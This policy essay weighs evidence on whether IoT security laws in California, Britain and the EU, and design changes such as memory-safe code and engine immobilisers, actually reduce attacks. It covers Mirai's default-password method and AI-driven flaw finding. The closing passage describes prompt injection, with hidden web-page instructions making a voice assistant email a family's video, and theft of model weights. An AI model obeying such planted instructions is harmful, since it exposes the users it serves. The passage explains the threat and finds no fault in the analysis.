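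US federal rules had required healthcare organisations to analyse their security risks since 2005, but when the health department audited a sample of providers and insurers in 2016 and 2017, only 14% were substantially meeting that requirement. The modest results in hospitals are therefore partly because some organisations ignored the rule for a decade, with little risk of being checked, and not only because the rule rewards documents over security.

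## Requiring products to be secure before they are sold

Hospitals and families can't repair the software in the products they buy, so design mandates make the manufacturer responsible for securing it. The case that most persuaded legislators was Mirai, malicious software that spread in 2016 because manufacturers had given thousands of devices the same password.

Three young Americans wrote Mirai to take over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a network of machines that one person can order to flood a target with traffic. Mirai tried internet addresses at random. When a device answered, Mirai tried to log in ten times, using a built-in list of 62 username and password pairs. Most were factory settings, such as the username "admin" with the password "admin".

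Mirai made only ten guesses per visit, but thousands of infected devices were guessing at once. If a camera's password was on Mirai's 62-entry list and every entry was equally likely to be tried, one visit had a 10/62, or about 16%, chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten visits succeeded was about 83%. There are about 2.8 trillion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters and digits, so the same method would almost never have guessed one chosen at random.

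Mirai infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016 attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for several hours many people in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit. The devices' owners could have done little to prevent this. Many of the cameras and recorders contained parts from the Chinese company XiongMai, and on some of them the password that Mirai guessed was fixed in the software, so changing the one on the settings page made no difference.

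### What California and Britain require

California's law, signed in 2018, requires the maker of a connected device to equip it with a "reasonable security feature". The feature must suit what the device does and the information it handles, and protect the device and its information from unauthorised access. The law specifies what counts as reasonable in only one case, when people can log in to the device from outside the local network. A password is then enough if it is unique to each device or if users must choose a new one before first using the device.

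If a baby monitor has a unique password but a second web address shows the video to anyone, the maker could call the password a reasonable feature, and the state could reply that it didn't protect the video. Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the statute. Makers don't have to publish a declaration of compliance, so researchers must buy and test devices to find out how many comply.

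The British regime is clearer but narrow. It turned three of the 13 guidelines in the government's 2018 code of practice into law. Makers may not use universal default passwords or easily guessed ones, such as a numbered series ("monitor1", "monitor2"). They must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report them can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. They must also publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

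The update rule requires makers to state how long they will provide updates, but the period can be short. A company that offers only six months of updates complies if it says so. The rule still helps with the lemons problem seen in used-car markets, because buyers who see that one monitor gets updates for five years and another for six months have a reason to pay more for the first.

Importers and retailers also have duties, and each product must come with a statement of compliance. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and says in its guidance, *Regulations*, that it will take a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). IoT, the internet of things, means everyday objects that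 connect to a network. The regime excludes medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle chargers and most laptops.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU act covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, except products with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale and must have secure default settings. Where relevant, it must also control who has access, encrypt data, collect only the data it needs, keep its essential functions running during an attack and install security updates automatically unless the user opts out.

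The ban applies only to known flaws, so a monitor with a flaw that nobody has found may lawfully go on sale. This could give makers a reason not to look for them, so the act requires regular security tests. Makers must also list the main software components in their products, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish details of a flaw once they have fixed it.

The maker assesses the product's risks to decide which of the detailed product requirements apply, and must justify leaving any out. This part of the act resembles a risk-management duty, and a maker could treat the assessment as paperwork, as some hospitals did with theirs. But a regulator can buy the monitor and test it, which is easier than checking how a hospital runs its network.

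Article 13 requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter (Springlex, *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). A manufacturer that expects parents to use a baby monitor for three years could stop after three, although families often pass monitors on. Manufacturers must show buyers the date this support ends, including at least the month and year, at the time of purchase.

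How strictly anyone checks a product before sale depends on its class.

| Class | Examples | Who does the conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Smart kettles, most apps | The maker |
| Important, class I | Baby monitors, routers, browsers, operating systems | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme |
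| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

Open-source products in the two "important" classes can avoid an outside check if their makers publish the technical documentation.

An outside body either examines the design documents and tests samples of the product, or approves and monitors the maker's whole quality system. Whoever does the assessment, the maker signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which European buyers know from toys and electrical goods.

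The amount of outside checking therefore depends on technical standards. If there is no recognised standard for baby monitors when the rules begin, every maker of baby monitors will need an outside body to check them. Under the act, governments should try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties apply.

The quality of the standards also matters. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) criticised a draft standard on handling vulnerabilities because it let makers use a customer service address as the contact for reporting flaws, and security researchers have had bad experiences with such addresses. The paper also reports that experts, some of whom had helped to write the standards, disagreed about what the act requires. In July 2026 the European Commission announced non-binding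 guidance with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

Regulators can fine a company that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can order a recall, buy products under a false identity to test them, and carry out coordinated checks of one type of product across several countries. Regulators can also act against a product that meets every requirement if it still poses a significant risk.

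| | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 | Main duties from December 2027 |
| Covers | Connected devices | Consumer connected devices | Nearly all connected hardware and software |
| Security updates | No explicit duty | State the period | Provide them for five years, or expected use if shorter |
| Check before sale | None | Maker's own statement | Maker or outside body, depending on class |
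| Stock made before the start date | Exempt if already sold | Covered if still on sale | Exempt unless substantially modified |
| Maximum fine | None specified | £10 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

Applying security rules to old stock involves a trade-off. British manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap products already in shops and warehouses. The EU avoids this waste, but a retailer could keep selling insecure monitors that reached the market before December 2027.

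### Reporting exploited flaws within 24 hours

The act's duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, when ENISA opened an online platform for the reports.

If the baby monitor's maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that strangers are using a flaw to watch children, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the maker's updates, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

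The maker must also tell affected users. The act's duty to fix flaws doesn't apply until December 2027, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date or that their makers substantially modify. So the act will require makers to report exploited flaws in most monitors already in people's homes, but never to fix them.

The maker reports to the national incident response team of the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, the platform passes the report to ENISA, and the team shares it with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. Because a list of flaws that have no fix is valuable to attackers, the national team can delay sharing a report, and in very exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only an outline.

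Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that companies must type each notification into a web form, in English, because the first version of the platform can't receive reports directly from their systems. A company that picks the wrong country's team may have to submit the report again. The platform will accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses later.

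As with data breaches, companies have some reason to stay silent. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, but national teams pass information to the regulators who can fine the company for poor security. The maximum fine is the same for failing to report as for selling an insecure product, €15 million or 2.5%. Micro and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. That makes sense given their small staff, but their products may be no safer than those of larger companies.

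Once a fix is available and the maker agrees, ENISA adds the flaw to a public European database, so the new duty may increase public counts of exploited flaws.

### Purchasing rules and pledges in the United States

The US federal government tried to use its power as a customer to make software more secure. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, installed it. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021. From 2024, companies that sold software to agencies had to sign a form stating that they had protected the systems they built it on, tracked where its components came from, checked it for vulnerabilities and set up a way for people to report flaws.

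This approach doesn't require legislators to regulate the whole market, and a company that improves its software for the government will probably sell the better version to everyone. But the form was only a declaration, and agencies usually received no evidence with it. A knowingly false declaration could lead to prosecution, but only if someone discovered it was false.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence for the cybersecurity agency CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for the attestation form, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of security, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. The requirement had covered all new federal software for only about 16 months, which is too short a time to show much effect on incidents, so the withdrawal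 isn't evidence that attestation had failed.

CISA also ran a voluntary pledge, which 68 companies had signed when it launched in May 2024 and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. They promised to work for a year towards seven goals, including fewer default passwords, wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer flaws of common types and a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies faced no penalty for missing the goals, and each chose how to measure its progress.

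Companies chose whether to sign the pledge, so comparing signers with non-signers would probably exaggerate its effect. A company's own progress report doesn't show what the company would have done without the pledge. The best test would compare products the pledge covers with products from the same company that it doesn't cover.

### How many makers comply

Panesar and colleagues at the British security company Copper Horse have the longest-running data on compliance. Each year since 2018, the company has checked whether makers of popular connected devices around the world give security researchers a way to report flaws.

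| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | |
| 2019 | 13.30% | +3.60 |
| 2020 | 18.90% | +5.60 |
| 2021 | 21.60% | +2.70 |
| 2022 | 27.11% | +5.51 |
| 2023 | 23.99% | −3.12 |
| 2024 | 35.59% | +11.60 |
| 2025 | 40.53% | +4.94 |

The 2025 figure represents 199 of 491 makers. Only 136 of them, or 27.7% of the 491, passed a fuller test based on the British law, which also requires a maker to say how quickly it will respond. The remaining makers aren't necessarily breaking the law, because some don't sell in Britain, but the list shows that Britain's requirement is far from normal practice worldwide.

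Makers new to the list do worse. Only 16 of the 68 that joined in 2025 had a policy. Another 35 makers left the list because they had stopped selling connected devices or their websites had disappeared. This turnover limits what any product law can achieve, since a company that no longer exists can't supply updates or pay a fine.

The picture is better in shops. The researchers checked up to 15 makers of popular devices at each of several large retailers. Every maker they checked at three British retailers, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, had a policy, compared with nine out of 15 at Amazon UK. Online marketplaces matter because 88% of the brands in the DSIT study sold through them. The researchers also found a vehicle tracker with no brand name on Walmart's website, and a regulator would struggle even to find out who made it.

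Before the British rules took effect, DSIT's researchers tried to survey 394 manufacturers and got answers from 33. Some companies declined because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. Among those that answered, 58% already had a contact for reporting flaws in all their products, 52% met the password rule and 27% published an update period. For each rule, at least 85% expected to comply by the deadline.

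The researchers then looked up 70 companies themselves and found public evidence of a reporting contact at only 24, so the survey probably overstates compliance. For passwords, the two methods gave roughly similar results, with 32 of the 70 companies at least partly compliant. The researchers couldn't tell whether 34 of the companies had published their update periods, although the rule was meant to let customers see them.

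### How much of the rise the law caused

From 2018 to 2022, the share of manufacturers offering a way to report flaws rose by an average of 4.35 percentage points a year. At that rate it would have reached 40.2% in 2025, and the actual figure was 40.5%. By this comparison, the British law, which took effect in April 2024, made almost no difference. In 2022, Panesar and colleagues forecast just under 40% for 2025, and they conclude that adoption has not sped up.

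The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sample grew greatly in 2023 and the share fell that year. If the added makers were mostly less careful companies, the fall doesn't mean that anyone abandoned a policy, and the larger group started from a lower level. A forecast made after the enlargement put the 2025 figure below 35%. Adoption was at least 5.5 points higher than forecast, or about 27 makers.

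Neither baseline shows what would have happened without the law. The government had been threatening to legislate since 2018, so some makers must have prepared early, and the earlier trend may include part of the law's effect. The 2018 code of practice may also have had some effect, though it is hard to call that effect voluntary when a law was threatened.

The content of the policies is better evidence that the law mattered. The share of makers passing the fuller test more than doubled in 2024, the year the British rules began. Of the 24 makers that had no policy in 2024 but had one in 2025, 20 included response times straight away. Some named the British act in their policies. Companies that only wanted to hear from researchers would have had less reason to do that.

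The figures for shops look like a natural experiment, since Britain had a law in force and the other places didn't yet have an equivalent.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73.3% | 86.4% | +13.1 |
| Continental Europe | 61.4% | 77.3% | +15.9 |
| United States | 45.3% | 77.8% | +32.5 |

The table can't support a reliable difference-in-differences estimate of the British law's effect, because the law was already in force in 2024 and both columns come after it. The calculation gives a negative effect of −2.8 points compared with continental Europe and −19.4 compared with the United States. The researchers also began limiting each shop to 15 makers in 2025. They had checked 29 at Walmart the year before, and a shorter list contains a larger share of famous brands, which tend to have policies. A global brand that writes a policy for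 Britain also improves the American figures.

Customers may bring about the same change without a product law. Of 48 companies that sell connected devices to businesses, 44 had a policy, even though the British consumer rules are not aimed at them. Corporate buyers may ask about security before they sign a contract, or these companies may be larger and more experienced.

The British law probably persuaded some makers to publish a contact and many to add response times, but it doesn't seem to have transformed the market. The EU act is a better test because its market is larger and its penalties include removal from sale. Panesar and colleagues predict about 43% for 2026 if the existing trend continues. A large jump above that trend around December 2027, when the EU will start requiring a policy for handling researchers' reports, would be good evidence that the act caused it.

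### What a published contact is worth

A contact for reporting security flaws helps only if the company responds. XiongMai, whose parts were in many of the devices that Mirai infected, passes the fuller test, which also requires stated response times. Apple fails because its policy doesn't state any. This is not evidence that XiongMai's products are more secure than Apple's.

The exercise bike company Peloton and the barbecue maker Weber also pass. HackerOne, which manages vulnerability reports for other companies, recommends response times to its clients. Peloton met those times for 11% of reports and Weber for 33%. Some of the reports may have concerned hardware flaws that take months to fix, but a researcher who hears nothing may give up or publish the flaw. Qardio, which made heart monitors, is listed as passing, although it had gone out of business by the time the researchers finished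 writing their study.

Other companies let their contact details go out of date. Tefal, which makes kitchen appliances, printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked in 2025. Several new adopters put their policies among the legal notices on their websites, where researchers are unlikely to look. These makers seem to have written their policies to satisfy the regulator.

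A disclosure policy doesn't always protect the person who uses it. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's own programme to report that a council app exposed other users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no breach of the Computer Misuse Act.

Evidence on passwords would be more useful, because Mirai exploited default passwords. But checking passwords usually means buying the product or finding its manual, while anyone can check a website for a contact in a few minutes. The best data are therefore on the contact rule, which has the weakest connection to attacks.

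### From compliance to infected devices

Neither Copper Horse nor DSIT's researchers counted infected devices or attacks, so their figures cannot show whether any of these laws reduced harm. DSIT does cite some evidence from before the British rules. The security company Kaspersky found that attacks on connected devices doubled between 2020 and 2021, and that most exploited weak passwords and flaws in network services. In 2022, hackers working for the consumer group Which? broke into dozens of test devices, including a baby monitor.

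The Kaspersky figure counts attempted attacks in many countries, so it doesn't show that California's 2020 law failed. Researchers could learn more by counting the devices in each country that still accept default passwords, then comparing Britain with similar European countries between April 2024 and December 2027, when only Britain had its rules fully in force. The comparison would measure the rules' effect on devices rather than on harm, and it would understate that effect if makers removed default passwords in every country at once.

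Even a successful comparison might provide little evidence about botnets. Many of the devices that Mirai infected were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while its target Dyn was an American company. A British or Californian law protects against such attacks only to the extent that makers also sell the improved product elsewhere.

Old devices delay the benefit further. Suppose a country has 10 million connected cameras, 30% of them with default passwords, and households replace a fifth of the original cameras each year. If a law cuts the share among new cameras to 5%, the overall share falls to 25% after one year and 15% after three. The EU act's main duties will have applied for three years by December 2030, when the Commission must publish its first evaluation. In this example, 1.5 million cameras would still have default passwords then, more than twice as many devices as Mirai infected at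 its peak.

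## Does secure design itself prevent attacks?

A design mandate reduces attacks only if the better design stops attackers and the law gets makers to adopt it. These two conditions need separate tests. For example, every maker could obey Britain's contact rule without preventing any attacks on cameras. A design change might also work while a law requiring it has no effect, because makers ignore the law or had already made the change. In that case, a government might do better to buy only secure products or to make companies pay for the losses they cause.

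Several companies have redesigned their products without a law telling them to, so it is possible to study the effect of the design alone.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

Suppose a baby monitor's software sets aside memory for a 20-character name, and someone sends it 500 characters. If the software is written in C or C++, nothing automatically stops it from writing the other 480 over whatever is stored next to the name. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the monitor. Software can also keep using memory it has already given up, which by then may contain something the attacker put there. Engineers call both mistakes memory-safety flaws. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of them by checking the code before it runs, while it runs, or both.

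Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. The figures come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), a 2024 Google post, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
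| 2025 | | Below 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, and the implied total number of flaws roughly halved. The falling share of flaws that involve memory safety can mislead on its own, because it also falls when other flaws become more common. The 2019 and 2022 figures imply that Android's other flaws roughly doubled, from about 70 to about 150, and Google noted at the time that the total had stayed fairly steady at around 20 a month.

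Google achieved this without rewriting its old code. Engineers gradually find and fix flaws in code, so most of the remaining ones are in code that is new or recently changed. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 14% (e^(−5/2.5)) remain after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but that code was getting older.

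Google acknowledged that better testing tools and other factors may have contributed. But other projects that adopted those tools saw no similar change, and memory-safety flaws remained at about 70% of the total across the industry, so the change of language probably caused much of the fall.

The new code also seems to be much safer per line. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++ code. In about 5 million lines of Rust, he counts one near miss, which Google caught before release. The exact ratio is unreliable because the Rust estimate rests on a single case and researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if the true Rust rate were 50 times higher, it would still be about a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

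Google's figures don't count hacked phones. The closest evidence is that memory-safety flaws made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used over several years, so the team removed the kind that attackers used most. Attackers may have switched to other flaws, other companies' phones or tricking the owners, and the figures can't show whether they did.

AI could also weaken the argument for leaving old code alone. Android's monthly update fixed 25 flaws in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and more than 200 in November (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). If much of that jump came from AI tools searching old code, the old code was less safe than its record suggested.

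### Blocked macros and chip cards

Attackers' responses are easier to see in two other cases. A macro is a small program stored inside a document. For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files with macros that installed malicious software once the victim clicked a button. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and began to introduce the restrictions. Over the same period, their use of archives, disk images and shortcut files, which could get around the block, rose by about 175%. Proofpoint counted email campaigns, not infected computers, so its figures don't show how much harm the change prevented.

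Payment cards moved from magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy, to chips, which produce a new code for each payment. Card networks encouraged the change in the United States by generally making shops without chip readers liable, from October 2015, for losses from counterfeits of chip cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by roughly three quarters within about two years.

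Chips in payment cards do not protect online payments, where the customer types in the card number. In Britain, which introduced chips about a decade before the United States, losses from payments made without the card present more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so fraud moving from shops to the internet explains only part of the rise. Card networks got shops to buy chip readers by shifting liability for fraud, without a law that specified the technology. This worked because a counterfeit card causes a clear loss that the networks can assign to someone. The approach does not carry over easily to a hijacked baby monitor, which harms a stranger who has no contract with the maker.

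### Engine immobilisers

The best evidence that a law can both change a design and prevent crime comes from cars. Thieves used to hot-wire cars to start them without a key. An electronic immobiliser blocks the car's circuits unless the right key is present. An EU directive adopted in November 1995 required immobilisers that met detailed specifications in all new passenger cars from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

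In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimate that the immobilizer requirement reduced car thefts in the Netherlands by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008, after accounting for thieves switching to cars without the device. They could separate the rule's effect from the general trend in car crime because the rule depended on when a car was made, not on how likely thieves were to take it. Theft had surged after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989, which may be why legislators acted, but that surge affected cars of every age.

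Van Ours and Vollaard found no displacement to related crimes such as motorcycle theft, but they found substantial displacement to older cars during the first ten years. Simply comparing thefts of new and old cars would therefore have exaggerated the benefit.

The device cost about €1,500 for each theft it prevented, a fraction of the benefit. Thieves stole about one in 200 Dutch cars in 1995. Halving that rate prevents one theft a year for every 400 cars, so the device cost less than €4 per car per year.

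Adoption in the United States suggests what would have happened without the law. Immobilisers appeared in the American and Dutch markets around 1990, but about 20 years later only a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90% of Dutch cars. American manufacturers were adopting the device anyway, so the directive mainly made adoption faster and universal. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime programmes, also classes immobilisers as effective, based on Australian evidence. That evidence is weaker because it compares cars with and without the device, and cars with immobilisers also tend to be newer.

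At first, thieves had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck, but after about ten years they learned to reprogram the car's electronics, which takes preparation and technical knowledge. Software defences may not last as long, because an attacker who works out how to beat one can publish a program that lets thousands of others do the same.

### Which security measures reduce incidents

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that linked the security measures organisations already use to real incidents. A 2021 review had concluded that the evidence couldn't show which measures reduced harm. By 2023, insurers, who know which customers made claims, had published much more evidence.

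Two measures consistently performed best. The first was reducing the attack surface, which means closing or switching off whatever outsiders can reach but the organisation doesn't need, and the second was installing patches quickly. One of the 18 studies, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared clients' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims.

| Measure | Marsh's score (higher means fewer claims) |
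|---|---|
| Removing unneeded services and settings ("hardening") | 5.58 |
| Restricting administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers for signs of attack | 2.23 |
| Training staff | 1.76 |
| Filtering email | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The bottom row is surprising because a Microsoft study in the same review found that multi-factor authentication, or two-step login, cut the risk to an individual account by 99%. A Google study found that prompts sent to a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

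Incomplete adoption could explain much of the gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of hijacking any account without two-step login. If two-step login cuts that risk by 99% and every account has it, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is about 10%. If 50 accounts don't have it, the chance is about 45%. Woods and Seymour suggest inconsistent adoption as one explanation, and add that Marsh's large clients may face more capable attackers.

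Automatic enrolment avoids some of these gaps. In 2021 Google switched on two-step login for about 150 million people who had not asked for it, and reported that hijackings of their accounts fell by half. That is well short of 99%, perhaps because Google was already blocking many suspicious logins, but the benefit reached people who would never have found the setting. Google didn't report whether attackers moved on to accounts without two-step login.

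Most of these studies show correlation, not cause. Organisations with two-step login were less likely to pay after a ransomware attack (69% paid, compared with 81% of the others), but two-step login doesn't help restore locked files, so these organisations were probably just better run. A study of web hosting companies found that size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and that adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more.

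The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of firms using Microsoft's Exchange email software made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. Another insurer, Coalition, found that organisations with software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim. These findings fit the idea that a product's design and support affect its customers' risk, though firms with old software may neglect security in other ways.

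Woods and Seymour conclude that requiring organisations to adopt specific measures is unlikely to reduce risk, because the results depend on how well each organisation carries them out. This is a serious objection to security checklists but a weaker one to design mandates, because a maker that switches on two-step login for everyone does the work once, so its customers don't have to. Their review didn't test that argument, however. It found much more support for helping organisations patch, for example by funding public lists of the flaws that attackers use, than for steering them towards safer products.

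### Cleaning up infected devices

A government could instead let insecure devices be sold and have internet providers clean up the infected ones. The best test of this approach involves Mirai, malware that took over cameras and routers by guessing their factory passwords. More than 87% of infected devices were on the networks of home broadband providers (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*), and only the provider can easily tell whose they are.

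The researchers followed 220 customers with infected devices at a European provider that had several million customers. Some received an email. The provider blocked others from all but 41 websites and a page explaining how to remove the infection. Blocked customers could regain full access by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection, and the provider lifted any remaining blocks after 30 days.

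Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of Mirai. The emails had no observable effect. But between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who weren't notified, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine therefore raised the cleanup rate by 18 to 34 percentage points.

Only 5% of the customers who got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months, although similar devices in the laboratory were reinfected within minutes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Some customers had only run antivirus software on their computers, which has no effect on an infected camera, so their success was partly luck.

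The provider also knew about only a fraction of the infections, because it relied on a daily list from a non-profit organisation that typically contained about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. Providers have little reason to do more, since they have to deal with annoyed customers while the benefit goes mostly to the targets of Mirai's attacks.

Blocking Mirai's routes into devices did not help much either. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) tracked infections at 342 providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. More than three quarters of the providers, together with their customers, had blocked some of the connections that Mirai used, but this had no significant effect on infections, probably because new versions of Mirai used other routes. Çetin and colleagues saw them switch mainly to devices' web pages, where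 factory passwords still worked.

General clean-up seemed to help. Providers in the top quarter for reducing infections of other connected devices had 48% fewer Mirai infections than those in the bottom quarter. For infections such as Windows malware, the difference was 29%. These providers may also have had more careful customers, and the study can't separate that effect from the clean-up. Mirai was still a dominant threat at the end of the study because manufacturers kept selling devices with default passwords.

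### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Developers can also make a product more secure by finding and fixing its flaws one at a time. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the results of AI searches show how much this approach can achieve once finding them is no longer the obstacle. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its models to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found.

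Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those they checked. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports, some of them unchecked, to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number than 629, with only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries marked fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked fixed, 193 had not yet been sent, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap to a difference in counting. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers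 have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed".

The choice also affects the trend. Earlier figures come from a copy of the May dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), a security project, and from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
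| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | | 202 | 217 |

The ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, and VulnCheck concludes that fixing has stalled. By Anthropic's count, which better measures how much software has changed, maintainers patched another 208 flaws, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. But the number of reported flaws without a patch still nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

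Some of the backlog isn't worth fixing. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. His results don't contradict the 94.2%, which covers only findings that outside firms had checked and counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Garrity also found that Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in its own account.

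Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws with CVE numbers that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. Slow fixes have probably done little harm so far, though attackers now have similar tools.

A shortage of people seems to cause most of the delay. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and many maintainers have little time to deal with them. Large companies can move faster. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Neither set of ledger figures covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

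Most of the flaws with CVE numbers that Anthropic has published are memory errors, and Rust would have prevented most of them. Memory errors could make up a smaller share of all flaws, since Anthropic's models may be especially good at finding them. Still, someone had to check and patch each one, and Android's engineers avoid that work whenever they write new code in a safer language.

### What the successes have in common

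The successful changes blocked a whole method of attack, whereas patches fix one flaw at a time. An immobiliser stops hot-wiring no matter which wires the thief tries, and a chip stops copying no matter how good the copy is. These changes also needed little from users. Drivers don't have to remember to switch on an immobiliser, and Google's enrolment reached people who would have ignored an email about it.

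Secure design changes worked best where the attacker's next option was much harder. Car thieves who could no longer hot-wire a car had to get hold of the key, but criminals who could no longer use macros only had to attach a different kind of file. Blocking macros therefore probably prevented less harm than the fall in their use suggests. Attackers could also switch to older products that lacked the new protections, as thieves could with older cars.

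In each case, those who made the change had a reason to make it. Google's engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust and had to undo larger ones about a quarter as often, so the safer code also took less work. Shops wanted to avoid paying for counterfeit-card fraud, and carmakers had to obey the directive. The maker of a cheap camera has no comparable reason to prevent attacks on strangers, so a law can add the most there.

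These examples probably make secure design look better than it is, because companies publicise their successes and rarely report redesigns that achieved nothing. The immobiliser study is the main exception, since it used official Dutch theft records.

Britain's ban on default passwords resembles the immobiliser in many ways. It blocks Mirai's original method, requires little of the owner, and can be checked by an inspector who buys two cameras and compares their passwords. The EU act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is less like the immobiliser, because it deals with flaws one at a time.

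## What frontier AI laws require so far

AI laws contain few rules as definite as a ban on default passwords. Most of these laws require companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to write down how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. The companies largely decide what to promise in the risk document.

### Two meanings of "secure by design"

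Suppose the baby monitor's maker adds a voice assistant that runs on a frontier model and can search the web. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page that make the assistant email him the family's video when it reads the page. Engineers call this prompt injection. He could also break into the AI company and copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, then run and alter the model himself. A model is usually called secure by design if its developer built it to resist attacks like these.

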